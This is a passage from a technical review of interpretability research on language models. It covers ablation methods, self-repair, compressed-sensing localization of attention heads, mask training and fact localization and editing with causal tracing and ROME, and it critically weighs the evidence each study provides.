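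The choice of replacement also changes which units look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of units with the ranking from matched prompts, which they consider the best of the older methods. The rank correlation was 0.59 for replacement with zero, about 0.83 for the average and for resampling, and 0.91 for the best constant. But the best constant is fitted to the task's own prompts, so, like an average over sums, it can hide the importance of a unit that only signals which task it is.

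### Damage that comes from the replacement

Spoofing can make a unit look necessary when it isn't. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, note that an ablation can produce a combination of activations that no input would produce. The model wasn't trained on such combinations, so its behaviour is hard to predict. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing an irrelevant unit can disrupt relevant ones in later layers, because all units write to the same residual stream. In that paper's experiments, a model cut down to the parts needed for one task had to keep more parts under zero ablation to maintain good performance.

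The same problem affects experiments that insert activations to restore an answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that it can also activate "hidden pathways" that produce the expected answer in a way the model never normally uses. A set of units can then pass a test of sufficiency because of these pathways.

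Repeating an ablation with different replacement values is a useful check. Li and Subramani set their units to zero, then repeated the experiments using averages instead and reached the same conclusions. Han and colleagues' separation between domains also held when the replacement values changed, although the size of the losses changed.

### When the rest of the model compensates

An ablation can also make an important unit look unimportant. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the score of the model's preferred next token. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how much the score fell.

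Removing a layer should lower the preferred token's score by at least the layer's direct contribution, because later layers also lose that layer's output. On 1,209 factual prompts, the drop was smaller than this for most layers and prompts. When one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP blocks that normally lower the preferred token's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

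Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so that can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a small loss as proof that a unit is unimportant. They suggest that more important units are more likely to have backups.

The two responses affect attribution differently. Suppose a head raises the right token's score by 1.0, and a later MLP block reacts by lowering it by 0.7. Removing the head also removes the reaction, so the score falls by 0.3, which accurately measures the head's net contribution to the intact model. Now suppose there is no such reaction, but a backup head adds 0.7 whenever the first head is missing. The score again falls by 0.3, but this is a false negative, because the first head contributed the full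 1.0 in the intact model. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to look at how the later units change when the first head is removed, or remove the suspected backup as well.

Reactions like the MLP block's are common even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite and 0 means unrelated. These corrections were especially common on numbers, dates and punctuation. Some apparent self-repair in arithmetic may therefore just be the loss of a correction the next layer would normally make, though these measurements are of whole layers, not single neurons or heads.

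Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as the change in the right token's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct}$$

If an attention head contributes 0.5 to a score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair for many later heads across several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

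Part of this comes from normalization rather than backup heads. Before calculating the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. This offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, a figure Rushing and Nanda treat as rough. Zeroing a head can change the stream's size the most, so they recommend either avoiding it or holding the divisor fixed during the ablation.

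Self-repair is less of a problem if the goal is only to find which units matter at all. A few units usually matter far more than the rest, and they will still stand out if self-repair hides half of each one's effect. Precise rankings are less trustworthy because some units may have better backups than others.

### Switching off random groups of heads

Even without these errors, removing units one at a time takes many runs. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so finding the one whose removal does the most damage takes 1,024 tests. A greedy search removes that head, tests all the others again, and repeats until it has removed five, which takes about 5,120 tests. Bair, Xu and colleagues needed only 100 tests to find heads for GSM8K, a set of school math word problems (*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, 2026).

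In each test, they set a different random 2% of the heads to zero, about 20 at a time, and recorded the model's accuracy on 100 problems. They balanced the groups so that each head was off about equally often, which works out at roughly two of the 100 tests. If $y_i$ is the accuracy in test $i$, and $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 when head $j$ is off and 0 otherwise, their model of the results is

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{1024} \Phi_{ij}\, x_j + \varepsilon_i$$

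Here $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head on, $x_j$ is the effect of removing head $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Suppose an intact model scores 80%. It scores 50% without heads A and B, 50% without A and C, and 80% without B and C. The effects that fit these scores are −30 points for A and 0 for B and C.

In the real problem, 100 results have to determine 1,024 effects, so countless solutions fit. Bair and colleagues choose among them with the Lasso, a regression that penalises the total size of the effects. With $M$ tests, it minimises

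$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j \Phi_{ij}x_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|x_j|$$

The penalty sets most effects to exactly zero. This works if only a few heads matter for the task, which Bair and colleagues call the sparsity assumption. If $k$ of $N$ heads matter, compressed sensing theory implies that the number of tests needed grows roughly as $k\log(N/k)$, much more slowly than $N$.

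Their other assumption is additivity, meaning that removing several heads does about as much damage as the total from removing each alone. This fails when heads back each other up. Suppose two heads can replace each other, so that accuracy falls only when both are off. If each test switches off a random 2% of the heads, the chance that any of the 100 tests switches off both is only about 4%. The method therefore almost always misses such a pair, and the heads it does find are those without a good backup.

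There is some evidence that interactions between heads matter. The full greedy search partly accounts for them because it retests every remaining head after each removal. It found five heads whose removal lowered GSM8K accuracy by 55.4 points, compared with 48.4 points for the best comparable run of the random-group method. That 7-point gap is modest, given that the greedy search ran about 50 times as many tests.

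### What the five maths heads do

Bair and colleagues zeroed the five heads with the most negative estimated effects and tested the model on complete datasets. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 40.6 points, from 78.5%. Average accuracy on four general tests fell by 1.0 point. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages instead lowered accuracy by 36.3 points on GSM8K and 1.0 point on the general tests, so the result doesn't depend on using zeros. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8.

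The task-specific heads are necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, the model did poorly when Bair and colleagues kept these heads and switched off most of the others.

As with MathNeuro, the selected parts might only help the model write long solutions, which GSM8K requires and the general tests don't. One reason to suspect this is that the random baseline did more harm on GSM8K than on any of the other seven tests, perhaps because a long solution has many steps that can go wrong.

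But removing the GSM8K heads also lowered accuracy on Arithmetic, a set of short sums, by 60.2 points from 85.3%. Arithmetic is scored by the likelihood the model assigns to the answers, so the model doesn't have to write a solution. Removing five random heads left accuracy on Arithmetic about the same. Removing the heads found with Arithmetic lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 37.2 points. The need to write long answers therefore can't explain the result in this model.

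The need for long answers could still explain the loss of accuracy on GSM8K in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. Removing its GSM8K heads cut accuracy on those problems from 32.9% to 10.1%, but on Arithmetic only from 51.7% to 49.7%, so the model doesn't need these heads for short sums. The five heads found with GSM8K and the five found with Arithmetic did not overlap. Code generation would be a useful comparison because it also requires long answers, but Bair and colleagues do not report how removing the maths heads affects it.

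Even in the larger model, "maths heads" may be too broad a name. Two heads account for a loss of about 35 points, and Nikankin and colleagues had found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. These heads may mainly supply the numbers for a calculation done elsewhere. If so, removing them could also hurt performance on questions like the one about Paul's pens, where the model only has to find the right number.

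The other three heads are much less certain. Bair and colleagues compared their lists with the five heads whose individual removal did the most damage. On average, the method found a third of those five with 100 tests, 40% with 200 and 53% with 300. They explain that only two heads matter much, so the rest of either list is partly noise. The list from individual removals also calls for caution, because searching 1,024 heads will turn up some by chance unless the researcher corrects for the number of tests.

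Results can differ even more between scoring methods. Li and Subramani used two gradient-based methods to choose attention heads and MLP blocks for the same tasks. On Han and colleagues' measure of overlap, the two methods' sets for the same task scored only 0.23, while the sets that one of the methods chose for different tasks scored 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the result more than the choice of task did.

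### Heads that break almost everything

Bair and colleagues repeatedly found some of the same heads regardless of the task, mostly in the first two layers. They called these universal heads and excluded them from the task-specific results. Removing one of them from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 1.2% on GSM8K and from 85.3% to zero on Arithmetic, but it also lowered scores on the general tests by an average of 37.9 points. The damaged model often repeated a single sentence from its solution to a maths problem. When asked for various programs, it always wrote one that checks for prime numbers.

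A narrow set of control tests can miss such a head. The table shows the percent accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B before and after removing another universal head.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| Arithmetic | 85.3 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.0 | 67.8 |
| Continuing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 79.3 | 31.5 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 68.3 | 0.0 |

A researcher who used only MMLU as a control would have classed this as an almost perfect maths head.

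Excluding universal heads makes sense in a search for specific ones, but it also makes the remaining heads look more specific as a group. The small loss of 1.0 point on general tests applies only to the heads left after this filter, so it doesn't show that everything the model needs for maths is specific to maths.

This helps reconcile the result with Li and Subramani's finding that sets of heads and MLP blocks are barely specific to their tasks. Their sets contained up to 10% of these units, including many MLP blocks that every task used. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 units appeared in the sets for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani removed only the units in one task's set but not in another's, most tasks still showed little specificity. Addition was the exception. Removing its exclusive units eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.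 So addition may depend on a few fairly specific heads and many units that all the tasks use.

### Heads that serve a test format

The same method gave a misleading result when Bair and colleagues used it to look for dangerous knowledge. Their test, WMDP, has multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing a single head lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 64.5% to 23.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points on GSM8K and rose by 2.2 points on Arithmetic.

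Removing the head also lowered accuracy on MMLU, which covers ordinary subjects in the same format, from 60.4% to 23.7%, roughly chance. Bair and colleagues therefore conclude that the head helps the model answer knowledge questions in multiple-choice format, not just those about dangerous topics. They found a similar head in Llama-3.2-1B but none in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the five heads found for the biology questions lowered accuracy by only half a point.

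The head may have an even narrower role, helping the model connect an answer with its letter. Removing it didn't lower accuracy on ARC Challenge, which also consists of multiple-choice science questions. Standard testing software usually scores the text of the answers on ARC but the letters A to D on MMLU and WMDP. Asking the WMDP questions without answer options would show whether the model still has the knowledge. An auditor who relied on the original test could declare a model safe when it had only lost the ability to pick a letter.

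### Transistors for a video game

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried ablation on a device that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the 6502, a processor from early home computers, while it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong. They removed one transistor at a time, checked which games still worked, and found that some removals broke only one game.

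The chip has no part for Donkey Kong. Its transistors carry out basic operations such as adding, and removing one stops only Donkey Kong if that game needs its operation and the other two games don't. By the usual definitions, that transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong and specific to it, but it would have got a different label with a different selection of games.

The two main maths heads could have got their label in this way. If they fetch numbers from the prompt, they will look specific to maths as long as none of the other tests depends much on fetching numbers. Adding more tests of general ability won't help unless some require the operation the heads carry out.

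### When removal makes the model better

Removing weights can also improve a model. *How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models* investigates earlier findings that models reason better after certain components of their weight matrices are removed. It traces the improvement to general associations between words, which models tend to store in particular components, especially in the feed-forward layers. These associations can compete with the right answer. In the sentence about Mary and John, "the" is a common word after "to", but the correct next word is a name. Removing the association would make the name more likely. The paper studies this in small artificial models and in the Pythia family of language models, using simple reasoning tasks.

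The weights behind such an association affect the reasoning task without helping to solve it. A change in accuracy is a net figure, so it doesn't show helpful and harmful effects separately. If removing a unit makes 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same and the unit appears to have no role. Counting the two kinds of change separately would reveal the unit's effect.

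## Training a mask to find the weights a task needs

Removing units one at a time misses groups whose members can replace one another, and there are too many groups to test them all. Mask training searches for a group directly. A mask is a list with a zero or one for each weight or unit, which determines whether it stays in the model. Researchers keep the weights fixed and adjust the mask using gradient descent, the method normally used to adjust the weights.

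### From scores to zeros and ones

Gradient descent makes small changes, but a mask value can only jump between 0 and 1. Researchers therefore give each weight $w_i$ a continuous score $l_i$ and apply a threshold:

$$m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \sigma(l_i) > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad w_i' = m_i w_i \qquad \sigma(l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l}}$$

The model runs with the masked weights $w_i'$. A tiny change in the score almost never changes the mask, so the true gradient is zero and can't guide the search. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, applies the threshold when running the model but ignores it when calculating the gradient:

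$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_i} \approx w_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i'}\,\sigma'(l_i)$$

This is the first-order importance score, weight times gradient, apart from the sign and the factor $\sigma'$. Mask training recalculates it at every step, with the other removals already in place. If either of two neurons is enough for the task, both score about zero at first. Once the mask removes one, the other's gradient grows, so the mask keeps that neuron.

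To keep the mask small, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, add a penalty $\alpha \sum_i l_i$ to the loss, which pushes every score down at the same rate. For example, if a weight is 0.5, its gradient is −0.2 and its score is 0, where $\sigma'$ is 0.25, then the gradient of the task loss with respect to the score is $0.5 \times (-0.2) \times 0.25 = -0.025$. The task loss alone would therefore raise the score. The weight stays in the mask if $\alpha$ is 0.01, but an $\alpha$ of 0.05 outweighs the task gradient and removes it. Which weights a task "needs" therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of $\alpha$.

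Csordás and colleagues use only zeros and ones because a mask that could multiply weights by any number might change what the network computes. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, allow values in between during training. For each weight, they draw a random number between 0 and 1 from a distribution that depends on the weight's score, stretch the range to −0.1 to 1.1, and set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Many mask values are then exactly 0 or 1, and training can use the ordinary gradient. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same procedure and applies a threshold at the end.

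### A network that learned addition twice

In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a network to calculate two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, keeping only the last two digits of each. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs. The researchers then trained a mask to keep only the weights needed for the first sum. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Weights left in the network | First sum | Second sum |
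|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 |
| Only those the mask kept for the first sum | 100 | 1 |
| All except those | 20 | 94 |

The network had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. The researchers checked that the method could detect shared weights by editing the network so that its middle layers received both sums in the same form. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

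Csordás and colleagues also trained a network to add or multiply the same pair of numbers, as instructed. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between. They conclude that sharing depends more on where a problem's input enters the network and its output leaves than on the operation. So a mask can look specific to a task because it follows the input's route through the network.

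### Copying fine-tuned weights into the original model

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, used a mask to find what a model learns during fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They copied ("grafted") the selected fine-tuned weights into the original model and left the rest as they were:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{original}}$$

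Here $\gamma$ is the mask, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In RoBERTa-base, an older and fairly small model, fewer than 8,500 weights (0.01% of the total) were enough to keep over 95% of the fine-tuned performance. On film-review sentiment, accuracy was 92.3% with all the fine-tuned weights and 92.4% with the graft. On judging whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7% with the graft. Guessing gets 50% on this task, so the graft kept 91% of the margin over guessing.

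Random sets of this size did much worse, and so did the weights that had changed most. When the researchers set the weights outside the mask to zero instead of their original values, even a mask that kept 90% of the weights didn't preserve the skill. The 8,500 weights therefore hold an adjustment to abilities that the original model already had.

The result also depends on the fine-tuning method. With AdamW, a common training algorithm, no small graft worked well unless the researchers penalised changes to the weights during fine-tuning. In a model fine-tuned on eight tasks at once, the grafts for different tasks overlapped very little. The graft for judging whether a sentence answers a question also helped the model recognise questions with the same meaning. The researchers presume this is because both tasks have questions in their inputs.

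### One mask for each fact and question format

Elhelo and colleagues trained masks to mark neurons and attention heads for removal. Each mask targeted one fact in one format, such as France's official language in an open question. The other formats included filling in a blank, multiple choice, choosing the incorrect answer, judging a statement true or false, and questions that require two facts. The loss has a term for each property the researchers wanted, using their definitions of necessity, sufficiency and specificity:

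$$L = L_{\text{necessity}} + L_{\text{sufficiency}} + L_{\text{specificity}} + \beta L_{\text{sparsity}}$$

- **Necessity** is the squared difference between the probability of the right answer after the removal and the probability from guessing. The target is 0 for open questions and 0.25 for multiple choice. If an open question still has a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.81. For multiple choice, another term raises the combined probability of the wrong options to 0.75, so that the model still picks an option.
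- **Sufficiency** is the squared difference between the original probability of the right answer and the probability after the researchers replace the country's name with placeholder letters and insert the selected units' original activations.
- **Specificity** penalises changes to the same fact in other formats and to other facts in the same format. It also penalises the inserted activations if they restore any of those answers.
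- **Sparsity** is the share of all heads selected plus the share of all neurons selected, multiplied by $\beta = 10$.

The models have roughly a hundred times as many neurons as heads, so selecting one head is penalized as much as selecting about a hundred neurons. In one version of the experiment, the masks for Google's Gemma-2-9B contained no heads, which may reflect this larger penalty as much as how the model works.

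The researchers trained the masks for a fact one after another and didn't let a mask use units that an earlier one had selected. They used five wordings of each question for training and two others for testing. They also tested on other facts kept out of the specificity term.

For countries and official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the selected units lowered accuracy on the targeted task by 29% to 89%, and on the other tasks by at most 8%. Inserting the selected activations restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder letters. The results were similar for Gemma-2-27B with a higher sparsity penalty, except that inserting the activations selected for filling in a blank also restored 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions about official languages.

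The ban on reusing units doesn't explain these results. When the researchers lifted it, the sets worked about as well. The neurons for the same fact in two formats had an average overlap of 0.05, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.004 for random sets from the same layers. But the specificity term favours separate sets even without the ban, because removing a neuron that both formats need would also harm the format the search is meant to spare.

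The sets were less specific when the model reasoned in writing before answering, a situation the training had not covered. When Gemma-2-9B reasoned this way about which countries certain landmarks are in, removing the targeted format's own set lowered accuracy by 12% to 30%, compared with 20% to 72% when it answered directly. Removing the most damaging set for another format lowered accuracy by 11% to 31%, compared with at most 8% for direct answers. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that written reasoning draws on the sets for several formats. It is also possible that the sets are specific mainly under the conditions in which the search required them to be.

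### Learning a fact in one format before another

Elhelo and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on masks. They tested OLMo-3-7B on 230 facts at 105 points in its training. They counted a fact as known in a format once its probability, adjusted for guessing and averaged over ten wordings, exceeded 0.6, and a format as mastered once the model knew at least 25% of the facts in it.

They argue that if all formats draw on one store of facts, a model that knows a fact in one format should also know it in any other format it has mastered. The model did not in 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-format pairs they could test, and a 32-billion-parameter model did not in 50.3% of pairs.

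The 25% rule makes this test very strict. Suppose the model already knows every fact from open questions and is gradually getting better at multiple choice. When it first knows a quarter of the facts in multiple choice, the other three quarters count as failures, even if it knows them by the next checkpoint. Gradual improvement in a format can produce many failures even with a single store. Changing the probability threshold to 0.4 or 0.8 gave similar rates in the 7-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't remove this problem.

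The pattern of failures is also compatible with a single store. When the model knew a fact in multiple choice, or in a task that asked it to pick the incorrect answer, it also knew that fact in most other formats only 3% to 42% of the time. For facts it knew in formats where it had to produce the answer, the rate was 40% to 90%. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer takes less knowledge than producing one. If so, a weakly stored fact could be enough for multiple choice but not for an open question.

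### Masks that work in untrained networks

The search may be partly responsible for the separate sets. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) showed that a mask can make a network accurate even when its weights are never trained. They gave an image-recognition network random weights and trained only the scores, keeping the 30% of weights with the highest scores in each layer. The masked network classified 73.3% of images correctly on ImageNet, a large standard test, the same as a smaller, fully trained network with about as many weights as the mask kept.

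Ramanujan and colleagues explain this with a counting argument. If a random subnetwork works well with probability $q$ and there are $S$ subnetworks, the chance that none works is roughly

$$(1-q)^S$$

There are about $10^{29}$ ways to keep 50 of 100 weights, so even if only one subnetwork in $10^{20}$ works, about a billion should work. Real networks have millions of weights or more.

The same approach works for translation. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) reused a single layer of random weights at every depth of a transformer, with a different mask at each depth. The masked model translated German into English with a BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, of 29.45, compared with 34.66 for a trained model. The random weights had no role in translation until the search created the ability by choosing which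 of them to keep.

Elhelo and colleagues respond to the worry about search artifacts by citing their tests on new wordings and facts. These tests show that the masks are not just fitted to particular sentences, but they don't show whether a mask reveals an existing structure or creates one. A mask can work on new examples in either case, and Ramanujan and colleagues also tested theirs on new images.

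A search in a trained model has less need to create a new calculation. Csordás and colleagues tested whether their masks had created one by applying them to only about half of a network's layers. If a mask had created a new calculation, the masked layers shouldn't work well with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in nearly all cases. The exception was a very large network for the two sums, where accuracy still stayed well above chance. This is good evidence that masks trained to select the weights to keep usually leave the original calculation intact. It is less informative about Elhelo and colleagues' masks, which are trained to find a small set of weights whose removal breaks one answer and spares the others.

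### How a shared store could pass the test

Elhelo and colleagues argue that a single store can't explain their results, because damaging the store should harm a fact in every format, and damaging the part that handles a format should harm every fact in that format. This argument doesn't cover the case where the search damages both a little.

Suppose one store serves all formats, and the right answer starts with a score of 6, which $\sigma$ turns into a probability. The search removes some neurons that store France's language, which lowers the score by 4 points in every format. It also removes some neurons that handle open questions, which lowers the score by 4 points for every country. The table shows the resulting scores and probabilities.

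| | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| France | −2 (12%) | 2 (88%) |
| Japan | 2 (88%) | 6 (99.8%) |

Only the open question about France now gets a wrong answer. Measured by accuracy, the removed set is necessary for that fact in that format and perfectly specific to it, although the model doesn't store it separately. New wordings wouldn't expose the mistake, because the same neurons would handle them.

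The small overlap between the real sets counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which every mask for France removes the same neurons from the store. But if many neurons store the fact, each search could remove different ones. Comparing scores instead of accuracy would help test the explanation. In the invented example, France in multiple choice and Japan in the open question each lose half as many points as the target. If removing the real sets barely changes the scores in those two cases, the explanation fails.

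### The same search where there should be nothing to find

Cao and colleagues used an untrained model as a control. To find subnetworks for three language tasks, they trained masks on BERT together with a small classifier that reads off the answer. They then repeated the search after resetting BERT's layers to random values, and again after also resetting its word vectors. The table shows the scores as percentages.

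| Task | Trained | Layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling nouns, verbs and so on | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Finding grammatical links between words | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Finding names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The search scores 93.4 for labelling words in the trained model, and it gets within 6 points of that with random layers if the trained word vectors are kept. Most of the score is therefore weak evidence about the trained layers. For grammatical links, the gap is 33 points, so the trained layers contribute much more. The subnetworks' location is also informative, because Cao and colleagues found them concentrated in certain layers of the trained model, depending on the task, but spread evenly across the random layers.

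Elhelo and colleagues' search would need a slightly different version of this control, because an untrained model stores no facts that removing weights could disrupt. The mask could instead be trained to change the model's most likely next token on one group of prompts and keep it the same on all others. If this worked as well in an untrained model as in a trained one, finding such a set of weights in the trained model would be weak evidence about how it stores facts.

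Another control would use the trained model but group the prompts arbitrarily. For example, researchers could put "Monday" before half of the questions about France's language and "Tuesday" before the other half, then search for units needed only for the Monday questions. They could test the set on new wordings with the same labels, as they would for the question formats. There is no reason to expect the model to store France's language separately for each day, so a Monday set that passed this test would show that the search can find specific sets even for arbitrary groups. If the search failed, or needed many more units, the sets for question formats would be much more convincing.

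Elhelo and colleagues report neither control. A simpler check, which they also leave to future work, is to exclude the units already found for a fact and format, then search again for the same pair. If several separate sets passed the tests, it would be hard to call any one of them the place where the model stores the fact.

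## Testing a location by editing or fine-tuning the weights there

The best-known experiments on facts give little support to the inference that if a model stores a fact in one place, changing the weights there should be the best way to change the fact. Researchers rely on this inference when they locate a fact to decide which weights to edit, and when they treat a successful edit as evidence that they found the right location. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes locating a behaviour and then intervening on it as an established pipeline.

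### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced both a way to locate facts and a way to edit them. To locate a fact, they run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and they save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model miss the answer.
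3. In the restoration run, they use the noisy prompt again, but put back the saved activation at one token and one layer.

They call this causal tracing. The effect of an activation $h$ is how much restoring it raises the probability of the right answer $o$:

$$\text{effect} = P(o \mid \text{noise},\, h \text{ restored}) - P(o \mid \text{noise})$$

In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

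Tracing restores activations, so it shows where information about the answer is present, not which weights produced it. To connect activations to weights, Meng and colleagues held the MLP blocks at their corrupted values while restoring a hidden state. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, so information from those layers must pass through later MLP blocks to affect the answer. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name.

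### Rank-one editing

Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes the second matrix $W$ of one MLP block. It treats the matrix as a lookup table that turns a key (the neurons' activations for a subject) into a value (a vector with information about that subject). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It averages the neurons' activations at the last token of "The Space Needle" over several texts, which gives the key $k_*$.
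2. It searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how the model continues "The Space Needle is a".
3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which activations tend to occur together in Wikipedia text, and including it limits the damage to other facts. Suppose there are only two neurons and one output, $C$ is the identity matrix, and $W$ is (1.5, 1). The key (2, 0) gives an output of 3. To raise that to 5, ROME changes $W$ to (2.5, 1). The key (0, 3) still gives 3, but (1, 1) now gives 3.5 instead of 2.5, so an edit can affect other subjects with similar keys.

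After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the original answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. When one layer was fine-tuned in the ordinary way instead, the original answer was more probable for these subjects only 40.4% of the time.

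Edits generalised best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. Even if they were right, the location is coarse, because ROME can change every one of the matrix's roughly 10 million numbers in this model.

### Testing the match fact by fact

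That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether its result holds for individual facts. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit, for example in layers 16 to 20. If the inference is right, those facts should be easier to change in the layers where tracing placed them.

They used GPT-J and 652 facts that it knew. They edited each fact separately at several layers and measured how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability each edit achieved:

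$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

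The scores varied too little to show much of a relationship, because ROME averaged over 96% at every layer tested except the last. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. Success on reworded prompts varied more within layers, but tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points there. It also added almost nothing for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

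Hase and colleagues then made the editing problem more like tracing. They also tried MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-style edit over several layers, and fine-tuning with a limit on how much each weight could change. The table shows how much of the variation in rewrite scores, in percentage points, the tracing results explained beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

| Goal of the edit | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
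|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Produce the answer given under noise | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Make the true answer more likely | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Produce the true answer despite noise | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The relationship is strongest in the last row, where the edit has the same noisy input and the same goal as tracing, but it's small even there, and nobody needs such an edit in practice. The third row matters more for anyone who wants to remove knowledge, and in that row tracing was almost useless for choosing a layer.

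### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Both sets of results can be true because an edit can override a computation without changing the weights that perform it. Suppose layers 16 to 20 add 6 points to the score for "Spain" when the model is asked where the Autonomous University of Madrid is. An edit to layer 6 that ends up adding 10 points to "Sweden" changes the answer, although the later layers still add their 6 points to "Spain". Tracing would correctly identify layers 16 to 20 as the source of those 6 points, and layer 6 would still be a good place to edit.

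Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing shows where a fact happened to be stored during training, but an edit may work in other places too. Hase and colleagues find this puzzling, though, because arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers does great damage. It should therefore matter where information enters the residual stream.

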